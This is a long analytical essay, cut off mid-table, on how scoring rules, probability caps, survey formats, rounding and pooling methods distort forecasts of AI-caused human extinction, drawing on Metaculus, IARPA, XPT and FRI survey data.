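Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of doom at one in a million, but the forecasting site accepts nothing below 0.1 percent. Every forecast they can enter is higher than their belief, so their expected score falls as the forecast rises, and they do best by entering 0.1 percent.

| Entry | Expected Baseline score for a belief of one in a million |
|---|---|
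| 0.0001% (not accepted) | 99.998 |
| 0.1% | 99.855 |
| 1% | 98.549 |
| 5% | 92.600 |
| 50% | 0 |

If the lowest allowed entry is 0.1 percent, a forecaster who considers doom impossible should enter 0.1 percent, and so should one who believes the probability is exactly 0.1 percent. An entry of 0.1 percent is therefore a censored value that means "0.1 percent or less", while a reader can treat an entry of 0.2 percent as the forecaster's actual estimate. If 40 out of 100 honest forecasters enter the minimum, a reader learns that 40 percent of them believe 0.1 percent or less, but not how much less, which is a problem for anyone averaging the forecasts.

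A forecaster who believes the longest figure attributed to Yampolskiy, 99.999999 percent, gets the best expected score by entering the ceiling of 99.9 percent, so a reader should take that entry to mean "99.9 percent or more".

The argument that forecasts at the minimum allowed probability stand for even lower beliefs is weaker for questions about extinction. Some of those forecasts may come from people who think the risk is higher but enter the minimum to earn points, because they don't expect to be alive to be penalized if extinction happens.

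Prizes can also distort forecasts. Metaculus divides a tournament's prize money in proportion to the square of each entrant's total score, and anyone with a negative total gets nothing. It calls this method "essentially proper" if there are enough independent questions. But an entrant who is far below zero with two questions left has no prize money to lose by gambling on an extreme forecast.

### How little the cap costs

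For the honest sceptic, the cost of entering f instead of b under the log score is

b ln(b/f) + (1 − b) ln((1 − b)/(1 − f)).

With a belief of one in a million and an entry of 0.1 percent, this comes to 0.00099, or 0.14 points on the Baseline scale. Under the Brier score the cost is

(0.001 − 0.000001)² = 0.000000998,

or about one millionth. For comparison, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the gap between guessing 50 percent on everything and Metaculus's professional forecasters at 0.13 Brier points, which is about 130,000 times as much. A floor of 1 percent would cost the sceptic 0.01 in log score and 0.0001 in Brier score. By symmetry, a forecaster who believes 99.9999 percent loses the same amounts at the ceiling.

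The cap barely affects a sceptic's score, so the sceptic has almost no reason to object to it. But it prevents others from learning whether the sceptic believes the probability is one in a thousand or one in a million.

### Why a Brier contest barely rewards care in the tails

Even without a cap, a contest that uses the Brier score gives people very little reason to think hard about the *tails*, the probabilities close to 0 and 100 percent. Suppose a forecaster believes 0.1 percent but carelessly enters 1 percent. Another believes 50 percent and enters 51. Their expected losses are:

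| Mistake | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% instead of 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 51% instead of 50% | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

A forecast of 1 percent is wrong by a factor of ten if the true probability is 0.1 percent, and a forecast of 51 percent is wrong by one percentage point if the true probability is 50 percent. The expected Brier penalty for these errors is small and about equal, because it depends only on the difference in percentage points. Under the log score, the expected penalty for the first error is about 34 times as large as for the second.

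In a contest with mixed questions, the scoring rule affects where forecasters should spend their time. If an unlikely event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it 0.1 percent beats one who gave it 1 percent by 0.0001 Brier points. On an ordinary question where the answer is yes, a forecast of 70 percent beats one of 60 percent by 0.07 points. The gain on the ordinary question is about 700 times as large as the gain on the unlikely one under the Brier score, but only 17 times as large under the log score.

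This is one reason why *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for tournaments on threats to humanity, recommends log scoring. It also notes that someone who wrongly declares an event impossible can recover from the Brier penalty but never from the log penalty. On a site with a floor, they can recover from both, because the worst possible score is −897.

Some scholars want to go further and penalise forecasters more for underestimating an extinction risk than for overestimating it, because underestimating is more dangerous. The proposal rejects this because such a rule would no longer be proper. Forecasters would do best to exaggerate, and readers would have to guess by how much. If policymakers ignore anything below 1 percent, according to the proposal, researchers should educate the policymakers and leave the forecasts alone. That seems right to the extent that somebody later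 weighs the consequences, since a scoring rule doesn't measure how much a 0.1 percent chance of extinction should matter to a government.

Developers of language models that make forecasts often use the Brier score too. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one such system, uses the mean Brier score to compare the system with *superforecasters*, people selected for their strong records in past tournaments. So did ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). In October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, superforecasters scored 0.081 on ForecastBench and GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, where lower is better. A model that gave 1 percent to every one-in-a-million event would be penalized only 0.0001 per question, a two-hundredth of that gap. In March 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, FRI switched to a "Brier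 Index" from 0 to 100 percent, on which always guessing 50 percent scores 50. The index is easier to read, but it ranks forecasters in the same order, so it does no more to reward accuracy near 0 and 100 percent.

The choice of rule probably matters more when developers train a model than when they rank it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) lists the Brier score and cross-entropy, which is the average log score with its sign reversed, as proper rules. A model with unlimited data would end up at the same probabilities under either. But training works by small corrections, and if they act on the model's log-odds, their size is proportional to

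b − f under the log score, and 2f(1 − f)(b − f) under the Brier score,

where b is now the true frequency of the event. At a forecast of 50 percent, the Brier correction is half as large as the log correction. At 1 percent it is a fiftieth, and at 0.1 percent a five-hundredth. A model trained on Brier scores would therefore learn very slowly that some of its 1 percent forecasts should have been 0.1 percent.

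### How often certain forecasters are wrong

Forecasts are *calibrated* if events given a 10 percent chance happen 10 percent of the time, and so on for other probabilities. The best evidence on calibration at the extremes comes from a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years. They took the outcome rated most likely in each forecast and checked how often these outcomes happened.

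The forecasters were well calibrated on average, with 65.4 percent confidence and 63.3 percent accuracy, but they did much worse at the top of the scale. Forecasts made with 95 percent confidence came true 90 percent of the time, while those made with complete certainty came true only 84 percent of the time. The worst of these were made soon after a question opened, and Moore and colleagues compare them to swinging for a home run.

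In the supplement to the study, Moore and colleagues looked at 73 yes-or-no questions from the second year and found that 61 percent of the forecasters had claimed complete certainty at least once by entering exactly 0 or 1. Every question had at least one such entry. The tournament used the Brier score, so these forecasters could recover from a mistake. On questions where they entered only 0 or 1, their average Brier score was slightly better than for other forecasts (0.33 against 0.38), so they weren't simply reckless.

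The 84 percent figure makes it possible to estimate how much a cap would help overconfident people. Suppose someone enters the highest accepted value on a series of yes-or-no questions and is right 84 percent of the time. Their average Baseline score depends on the ceiling:

| Ceiling | Average Baseline score |
|---|---|
| 100% | minus infinity |
| 99.9% | −60 |
| 99% | −8 |
| 95% | +25 |
| 84% | +37 |

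Metaculus's cap is much too loose for these forecasters, and a ceiling of 95 percent would turn their loss into a gain. But it would also prevent forecasters who know the answer from going above 95 percent. A site has to choose one limit for both groups because it can't tell them apart in advance.

The study gives good reason to distrust certainty about contested questions, including P(doom), but its 16 percent error rate can't be applied to people who are certain about AI doom in either direction. IARPA chose hard questions and left out those where it put the chance of an event below 10 percent or above 90. People who were certain about the questions it kept had usually missed something. They would have been wrong less often on easy questions, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

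The study also shows that forecasters can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated at the extremes. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) describes a similar problem in statistical models that forecast a range of outcomes. A model can pass the standard calibration tests and still be unreliable about extreme events. Training it with a scoring rule that gives extreme outcomes more weight may improve its forecasts but doesn't guarantee calibration in the tail, so the paper considers adding a separate penalty to the score for measured miscalibration there. That only works if the data contain some extreme events, and there are none for human extinction.

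### How many questions a tail forecast needs

Checking a forecast of 0.1 percent takes far more questions than any human tournament has asked. Suppose somebody gives 0.1 percent to each of n independent events, and none of them happens. If the true chance of each event is r, the probability of seeing none is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of r at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

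(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Questions, with no events | Highest chance still compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 38 (XPT questions resolved by mid-2025) | 7.9% |
| 65 (average forecaster in the IARPA tournament) | 4.6% |
| 344 (all questions in the IARPA study) | 0.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The first three rows are generous because they count every question as being about an unlikely event. IARPA's tournament produced about 115 resolved questions a year. At that rate, collecting 3,000 would take 26 years, and collecting enough to check a forecast of one in a million would take 26,000 years.

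Even 3,000 questions may not be enough. If the true chance is exactly 0.1 percent, the forecaster should expect three of the events to happen, and the probability that none does is only 5 percent. If one event happens, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the forecaster would then need 4,700 questions. The questions also have to be independent. A forecaster who answered 3,000 questions about unlikely events in 2020 without foreseeing the pandemic would have been wrong about many of them at once.

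Language models make part of this easier because they can answer thousands of questions in a day. ForecastBench already generates half of its questions automatically from economic, financial and other data. A benchmark could include questions on whether each of 3,000 share prices will halve within a month. This would test tail forecasting, although nobody knows how well skill at forecasting share prices carries over to forecasting extinction. In the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an FRI employee writing in a personal capacity described the forecasting of low probabilities as "very little studied" and mentioned a project to change that.

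Philip Tetlock, who led the research on superforecasters, and Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, disagree about what to conclude from this shortage of evidence. Taleb and his co-authors argue that success in tournaments is no evidence of skill at forecasting the rare events that matter most. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) concede much of this in *False Dichotomy Alert*. They expect the benefits of training and selecting forecasters to shrink towards zero as events get rarer, and say that nobody has tested whether superforecasters can forecast tail risks. They also acknowledge the objection that it may take centuries to find out who is calibrated about such events, and that even then there would be only one run of history to judge by.

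They reply that nobody can avoid making these estimates. A government that prepares for pandemics but not for asteroids has judged one threat to be more probable or more harmful than the other, whether or not it wrote down a number. This is a good argument for stating a P(doom) openly so that others can criticise it, but it isn't evidence that the number is accurate or a reason to trust a superforecaster's 0.1 percent over anybody else's estimate.

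Researchers can get some evidence by waiting to see how long-range forecasts turn out. *Long range subjective probability* scores forecasts about slow changes, such as whether countries' borders would move or new countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Tetlock asked experts these questions in 1988 and 1997, and the last of them could not be answered until 2022.

### The first 38 answers from the XPT

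The XPT was designed partly to find out whether people who forecast the near future well have different views on extinction. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered up to 172 questions, with deadlines from a few years away to 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results for the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025.

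Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

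On these questions, the experts' log scores add up to −6.2 and the other group's to −10.4. The difference, 4.2, is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. If the four results were independent, a reader who started out trusting both groups equally should now favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But models that improve quickly at one benchmark tend to improve at the others, so the results aren't independent and the true ratio is much smaller, though it still favours the experts.

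Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts' median forecasts there were further off than the superforecasters'. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple algorithm that assumed nothing would change. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this was partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen. An algorithm that always predicts no change will score very well on questions about catastrophes as long as none occurs.

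The 38 results can't be used to determine whose P(doom) is right. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so a reader can't use the accuracy scores to choose between an estimate of 0.1 percent and one of 10 percent.

Humanity's survival since 2022 also does little to separate the pessimists' scores from the sceptics'. Suppose a pessimist gives AI doom a 10 percent chance by 2100, a sceptic gives it 0.1 percent, and both spread the risk evenly over the 78 years. The pessimist would have given humanity a 99.6 percent chance of surviving the first three years, and the sceptic 99.996 percent. Their log scores for those years differ by 0.004, a thousandth of the difference between the two groups on the AI questions. Most pessimists expect the danger to come later, which makes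 the difference even smaller.

The AI results could matter to P(doom) indirectly. A superforecaster who gave a low estimate because they expected AI to improve slowly now has a reason to raise it. But the benchmark scores don't affect a low estimate based on the expectation that people will keep even very capable AI under control, and no resolved XPT question tests that expectation.

The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and domain experts 9 percent. On the Baseline scale, the superforecasters will score 12 points more than the experts if the answer is no and 317 points fewer if it is yes.

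## How a percentage scale changes the answers people give

Many published P(doom) figures come from surveys, and the wording of the question can change the answers enormously. In a survey by FRI, the institute that ran the XPT, members of the public gave AI-caused extinction a 2 percent chance when asked for a percentage. When FRI asked again in a different way, the median answer was one in 30 million.

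### One sample, two questions

FRI ran the survey alongside the XPT to compare the tournament's participants with ordinary people. It recruited 912 college graduates through the online platform Prolific. Williams, who co-wrote one of FRI's posts on the tournament, says they were largely from the UK and the US. They gave a median probability of 5 percent to human extinction by 2100 and 2 percent to extinction caused by AI. Both medians fell between those of the XPT's superforecasters and its experts.

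FRI then went back to respondents from the same sample and showed them ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". FRI's research director discusses the results in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024).

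| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The AI estimate moved by 13.3 in log-odds, more than six times the gap between the XPT's experts and superforecasters on the same question. With a world population of 8 billion, a 2 percent chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means fewer than 300.

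The ratio between the two medians barely changed. The median for AI was 40 percent of the median for all causes in the first round and 50 percent in the second. Medians can't show whether individual respondents kept to the same proportion, but respondents may well have had an opinion about how AI compares with other dangers without having a settled opinion about how large any danger is.

Neither set of numbers looks like a considered estimate. *The Improbability Scale*, which proposes a new way to express small probabilities, lists the chance of a supernova close enough to Earth to cause significant biological effects. This works out at about 1 in 630 million per year, or 1 in 8 million between 2022 and 2100. The respondents' second median for extinction from every cause combined, including nuclear war and pandemics, was about half the figure for 2022 to 2100. That total is oddly small, even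 though such a supernova might leave many survivors.

The percentages also seem too high when compared with a familiar risk. A commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* puts the lifetime risk of dying in a car accident at 1 in 100, so someone who really believes AI has a 2 percent chance of causing extinction should consider that twice as likely as their own death in a car accident. It would be surprising if half of a general sample believed this, though some people do.

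### Two changes at once

Another commenter in the same thread took the result as very strong evidence of *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to numbers one has just seen. They thought a list of tiny probabilities pulls answers down, while a percentage scale pulls them up into the range from 1 to 99.

The survey can't show how much of the drop came from abandoning percentages, because FRI changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time. The order may also have mattered, because respondents gave percentages first and might have taken the repeated question, after a list of rare events, as a sign that the researchers found their first answer too high.

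The commenters disagreed about which change mattered more. One thought the examples would have the larger effect, and offered a small bet on it in case anyone ran a follow-up study. The commenter who had raised the issue expected the drop to persist with hardly any examples, because people mostly see "1 in X" used for remote chances, such as winning the lottery, and percentages used for events like elections, where the probability is usually between 5 and 95 percent. The same probability therefore sounds low as 0.1 percent and high as 1 in 1,000, and respondents who want to say "possible, but extremely unlikely" would pick very different numbers in the two formats.

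An experiment with four groups could settle the question. Researchers would randomly assign new respondents to one of the two formats, with or without the ten examples, and each person would answer only once. The table shows what the median for AI-caused extinction would be under four explanations, if the first and last groups repeated FRI's results:

| Group | Only the examples matter | Only the format matters | Both matter equally | Neither works without the other |
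|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage, no examples | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |
| Percentage, ten examples | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 50 | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 50 |
| "1 in X", no examples | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 50 |
| "1 in X", ten examples | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 30 million |

("Equally" here means that each change divides the answer by the same number, about 775.)

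The percentage groups would need an answer box that accepts many decimal places, since 1 in 30 million is 0.0000033 percent. If the box took only whole numbers, the researchers would mistake the effect of that limit for an effect of the percentage format.

The experiment would be cheap, because the effect is so large. Suppose individual answers vary with a standard deviation of three powers of ten, which is a very wide spread. With 50 people per group, the standard error of the difference between two groups' average logarithms would be

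√(3²/50 + 3²/50) = 0.6 powers of ten,

while the total effect to be explained is 5.8 powers of ten. Two hundred respondents would probably be enough to tell these explanations apart.

One commenter suggested a version with only two groups. The first would see tiny probabilities written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning. The second would see probabilities written as "1 in X", but only for fairly common events, down to 1 in 100. If the examples matter more, the first group should give lower answers, and if the format matters more, the second should. This would show which effect is larger, but not how large either is.

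Researchers could also ask each person to estimate extinction risk twice, with half starting with "1 in X" and half with percentages. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, did something similar with 1,147 respondents and two ways of forecasting continuous quantities. Each person answered the same two sets of questions in the first and last of five surveys, with the formats reversed.

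In another test on the public, FRI removed the lowest probabilities from its list of examples, and several respondents then chose the lowest one left. So the examples do affect at least some people's answers. Karger says in Rodriguez and Harris's interview that these respondents could be badly miscalibrated or could only mean that they think the risk is very low. In the second case, their answers are censored values, like entries at Metaculus's floor.

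### Are experts affected too?

These results would matter more if AI researchers and experienced forecasters were as easy to sway as educated members of the public. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought that they probably weren't. The employee reasoned that most of the XPT's experts already had views on these risks, so the format would affect their answers less, and that superforecasters should be more fluent with probabilities.

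The commenter who suspected anchoring agreed that the effect would be smaller but replied that how much smaller was still unknown. Asking for answers as "1 in X" might lower the superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000, which would be a much smaller drop than the public's and still change the risk estimates completely. Applied to the tournament's medians for AI-caused extinction, those drops would take the experts from 3 percent to about 1 in 330,000 and the superforecasters from 0.38 percent to about 1 in 260,000, leaving the experts slightly less worried than the superforecasters. Nobody had measured the real drops, and as of September 2024, according to Karger, FRI had not tried the experiment on either group.

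There is some evidence that superforecasters can give very low probabilities even on a percentage scale. Their median for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.0001 percent, so at least half of them gave one in a million or less. This makes it less likely that their median of 0.38 percent for 2100 was just a way of saying "tiny", though it doesn't show that they would have given the same probability as "1 in X".

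Experts can struggle with a probability scale. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an attempt to get probabilities from medical experts on cancer of the oesophagus. The experts marked their answers on a horizontal line labelled 0, 0.5 and 1, and felt uncomfortable with it because it gave them very little to go by. They also had to mark several answers on the same line, which seemed to tempt them to space their marks in a visually pleasing way.

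Two other methods didn't work well either. In one, the experts had to picture a hundred patients with particular characteristics, which was nearly impossible because the disease is rare in the Netherlands. In the other, they had to compare medical events with lotteries, while the researcher adjusted the odds of the lottery until the expert found both equally likely. The experts found many of these lotteries hard to imagine because they involved rare or unethical situations, and the method took too long for a project that needed several thousand probabilities.

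The study is only weak evidence about P(doom), because it asked experts for thousands of numbers, while surveys about AI ask for a few, and the experts also had trouble with the mathematical notation. But it suggests that people can know a subject well and still be unable to express their knowledge as a probability.

The XPT's background material on AI risk also showed participants seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5 percent. One participant, who put AI-caused extinction at 22 percent, suspected that many others had treated the 10 percent given by the philosopher Toby Ord as the most pessimistic respectable answer. However, another participant thought the earlier surveys had drawn on people much like the XPT's experts. In that case, the answers would have been similar even if nobody had read the list.

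### When 50 percent means "I don't know"

A percentage scale has a midpoint, which some people choose when they have no idea how likely an event is. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin found that respondents often use "50 percent" this way, like the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty". A reader can't distinguish these answers from those of people who think the probability is 50 percent.

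Karger seems to expect this behaviour too. The XPT rewarded participants for predicting other people's answers to its long-range questions. He explains that this only works if those people are well informed. A forecaster predicting a random New Yorker's answer to a question about a complex topic might do best by reporting 50 percent.

Even a few people who answer 50 percent because they have no opinion can greatly distort an average. If 90 out of 100 people answer 1 percent and the other 10 answer 50 for this reason, the mean is 5.9 percent. A survey could avoid this by offering "don't know" as a separate answer, or by asking everyone who enters 50 whether they mean an even chance or are just unsure.

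The midpoint may also attract people who do have an opinion but split the question into steps. Some estimates of AI risk multiply the probabilities of several conditions that all have to hold before a catastrophe happens. One XPT participant speculated that people fail to imagine each step properly and drift towards 50 percent, which biases the result towards figures of around 5 percent. With six steps at 60 percent each,

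0.6⁶ = 0.047, or 4.7 percent,

while six steps at 10 percent each would give one in a million. The participant had no data to support this, and a careful forecaster may have good reasons for putting every step at 60 percent. Still, someone who knows almost nothing about the steps could arrive at a respectable-looking 5 percent in this way.

The "1 in X" format has no midpoint, because X can be as large as the respondent likes. People who don't know what to write can't default to the middle, so they have to find a number elsewhere, such as in a list of examples.

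### Making room near zero

Small probabilities are hard to elicit, even from people who want to answer carefully. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a plan written with FRI, writes that people usually treat very unlikely events as if they had no chance of happening, but treat such an event as much more likely than it is when someone asks them to think about it. Morris calls this the "Heisenberg effect" of forecasting, after the idea in physics that measuring something disturbs it. If it applies to extinction, asking people for their P(doom) raises their estimates.

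Steven Woloshin and colleagues, who study how patients understand medical risks, designed a scale from 0 to 100 percent with a magnifying glass drawn over the part below 1 percent. Inside the glass, the scale is logarithmic, so people have room to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000.

Bruine de Bruin and colleagues used a simpler method in a study of swine flu. People first answered on a percentage scale, and anyone who answered between 0 and 1 percent got a second question with finer options in that range. Fewer people ended up at exactly 0, and the revised answers better predicted their attitudes and behaviour, which is good reason to think the finer answers contained real information. But people know a lot more about catching flu than about extinction, and anyone who wrote 2 percent to mean "very unlikely" would not get the second question.

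*The Improbability Scale* would replace percentages altogether. It uses the formula

IS = −log₁₀(p),

so that a certain event has the value 0, a 1 percent chance has the value 2, and one in a million has the value 6. Each additional point makes the event ten times less likely. The following table adds the two answers from FRI's public survey to some of the examples in the proposal:

| Event | Value on the scale |
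|---|---|
| Rolling a seven with two dice | 0.8 |
| AI-caused extinction by 2100, asked as a percentage | 1.7 |
| A given birthday falling tomorrow | 2.6 |
| Being struck by lightning within a year | 5.4 |
| Being dealt a royal flush in five cards | 5.8 |
| AI-caused extinction by 2100, asked as "1 in X" | 7.5 |
| Winning the Powerball jackpot | 8.1 |

The numbers on this logarithmic scale are small and easy to remember, and people can compare them with events that mean something to them. But the scale puts very high probabilities very close together. A P(doom) of 90 percent becomes 0.05, and one of 99.9 percent becomes 0.0004.

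The "1 in X" format has the same weakness at the high end. If X has to be a whole number, the highest possible answers are 100 percent (1 in 1), 50 percent (1 in 2) and 33.3 percent (1 in 3). Someone with a P(doom) of 70 percent has to choose between 50 and 100 percent or, if decimals are allowed, write "1 in 1.43". This probably made no difference to the medians in FRI's survey, but it could distort many answers in a survey of people who worry about AI, just as whole percentages distort sceptics' answers.

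Stan Pinsent, a reader of Morris's plan, proposed asking in two steps. Respondents would first choose a range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. They wouldn't need to know how often lightning kills people. To include the pessimists, a survey could offer matching ranges for the chance of survival. The researchers would still have to decide where the ranges end, and answers in the lowest range would be censored.

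Pinsent also suggested showing respondents what their answers imply. Someone who gives a 1 percent chance of extinction from biological causes and a 0.8 percent chance from natural pandemics would see that they attribute 80 percent of the biological risk to natural pandemics, and could change either number. Such checks might have helped in the XPT. One participant recalled that some people gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible.

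### Can examples make people more accurate?

Karger believes that most people can't tell probabilities like 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million apart, because they rarely deal with events that unusual. Besides pulling answers down, the reference events in FRI's survey may have taught people the difference by giving examples from across the whole range.

He tried this on Luisa Rodriguez during the interview by asking her for the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings were probably more dangerous, because of allergies, and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The right answer was about 1 in 50,000. The lightning example had moved her estimate from at least 20 times too low to 1.4 times too low.

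This example involves only one person and one question, and Karger says he doesn't know whether such examples help on average. Lightning was also an unusually useful comparison because Rodriguez knew enough about both dangers to rank them. Knowing the chance that a newborn becomes president may help a respondent understand what 1 in 10 million means, but it has no bearing on AI, so they still need some other reason to think that extinction is more or less likely than that.

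Researchers can test answer formats on risks with known frequencies. They can ask one group to estimate the risk of death from lightning, stings and falling refrigerators in percentages, ask another group to use a different format, and compare both sets of answers with mortality statistics. Karger suggests moving gradually from such risks towards questions like extinction. For example, the chance that a random person will die from lightning 50 years from now depends partly on today's frequency and partly on unknown future technology. A format that worked well for both present-day and future risks would be a better choice for P(doom), though nobody could check its accuracy on extinction itself.

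In 2023, Morris announced that FRI would study whether top forecasters could make consistent judgments about tiny probabilities, and whether those judgments were accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probabilities. FRI was also testing new ways to ask about risks, such as asking whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one. A year later, Karger described a large experiment, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, in which some question formats were producing more accurate low-probability forecasts than others. The experiment had data from only a few hundred people at that point, and Karger didn't know whether the result would hold up.

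### Rounding

Most people round their answers. The economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari studied survey questions that ask for a "percent chance" and found that the answers cluster at multiples of 5 and 10. Finer answers, such as 1 or 2 percent, appear mostly near 0 and 100. They suggest treating each answer as a range and using a person's answers to other questions to work out how coarsely that person rounds.

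| Answer | Rounding to the nearest 10 | Rounding to the nearest 5 | Rounding to the nearest 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0–5% | 0–2.5% | 0–0.5% |
| 1% | not possible | not possible | 0.5–1.5% |
| 5% | not possible | 2.5–7.5% | 4.5–5.5% |
| 10% | 5–15% | 7.5–12.5% | 9.5–10.5% |

Rounding to the nearest 5 makes little difference in the middle of the scale, where 50 percent stands for anything from 47.5 to 52.5. But an answer of 5 percent covers beliefs from 2.5 to 7.5 percent, a threefold difference, and an answer of 0 covers everything from 2.5 percent down to impossibility. If a respondent's other answers are 20, 35 and 60, they may be rounding, so a researcher should not read their 0 as certainty that AI is harmless.

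Rounding can also make a group's estimate look more certain than it is. One commenter on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* suspected that this partly explains the narrow confidence intervals around the XPT's medians. If 40 out of 100 people answer exactly 1 percent, the median can easily stay at 1 percent across repeated samples, even if those 40 people have quite different beliefs.

Evidence from geopolitical forecasting suggests that some people who write 1 percent have a more precise belief to report. The Early Warning Project, which assesses the risk of mass atrocities, cites an analysis of data from a four-year forecasting experiment. The analysis found that numerical estimates contained useful information that vaguer ones would have lost, and that precision was most valuable for very small probabilities. But the participants had practice and regular feedback. People answering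 a survey about extinction for the first time don't, so those who write 1 percent may have no more precise belief.

### What an answer of 1 percent can mean

A respondent who answers "1 percent" may have thought about the question and concluded that the chance is about 1 in 100. If so, they should give roughly the same answer in any format and consider extinction by AI about as likely as their own death in a car accident.

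Respondents who answered 1 percent may also have rounded. If they rounded to the nearest whole number, their actual estimate could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5 percent, which is close enough for most purposes. They weren't rounding to the nearest 5, because that would have produced 0 or 5.

Respondents who rarely work with probabilities may instead have used "1 percent" to mean "very unlikely", and might have been just as happy to write one in a million. Larger numbers can also be used loosely. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and still put the chance of extinction at about 15 percent.

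To help separate these meanings, a survey could ask everyone who answers 1 percent a second question: is AI more or less likely to cause human extinction than lightning is to kill a particular person? If someone says "less likely", their two answers differ by a factor of at least 3,000, and the interviewer can ask which one they meant.

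## How averages and medians treat estimates near the ends

The XPT's headline figures are medians, which don't show how very widely the forecasts varied. The medians below for AI-caused extinction come from a summary of the tournament's AI forecasts by Hadshar and FRI. The XPT counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. There were 88 superforecasters and 29 domain experts, in this case experts on AI.

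| Deadline | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The groups' estimates differ by 2.6 percentage points for 2100 and hardly at all for 2030, but the ratio between them is largest for 2030.

A floor doesn't change the order of the forecasts, so the median either keeps its value or rises to the floor. If the XPT had accepted nothing below 0.1 percent, both medians for 2030 would be 0.1 percent, hiding a 200-fold disagreement. With a floor of 1 percent, the superforecasters' medians for 2030, 2050 and 2100 would all be 1 percent, and a reader could reasonably conclude that the superforecasters expected all of the danger to come before 2030.

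The spread within each group is wider still. The highest superforecaster estimate for 2100 is about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Seven people across both groups answered exactly 0. Among everyone else's forecasts, 5 percent were below about one in a million and 5 percent were above 37 percent. The AI experts agreed with each other somewhat more about 2100. Apart from two much lower answers, their estimates were spread fairly evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from one in a thousand to near certainty. Their estimates for 2030 covered about ten powers of ten.

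When answers are this spread out, the choice of average can matter as much as the answers. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, describes a 2022 chart of expert estimates as roughly evenly distributed between 0.1 and 100 percent on a logarithmic scale. For a group with exactly that distribution,

median = √(0.001 × 1) = 3.2 percent,

mean = (1 − 0.001) / ln(1000) = 14.5 percent.

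A journalist could truthfully report either number as the experts' average view.

### Pooling five estimates

*Pooling* forecasts means combining them into one. The *mean* is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of forecasters. The *median* is the middle probability when the probabilities are in order. To get the *geometric mean of odds*, an analyst converts each probability to log-odds, averages the log-odds, and converts the result back to a probability.

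Suppose five people estimate P(doom) at 0.0001, 0.1, 5, 20 and 99 percent. The mean is 24.8 percent and the median is 5 percent. Their log-odds are −13.82, −6.91, −2.94, −1.39 and +4.60, which average −4.09, so the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 1.6 percent. The next table shows what happens if a forecasting site replaces every estimate beyond its limits with the nearest one allowed.

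| Method | No cap | Cap of 0.1–99.9% | Cap of 1–99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 24.8% | 24.8% | 25.2% |
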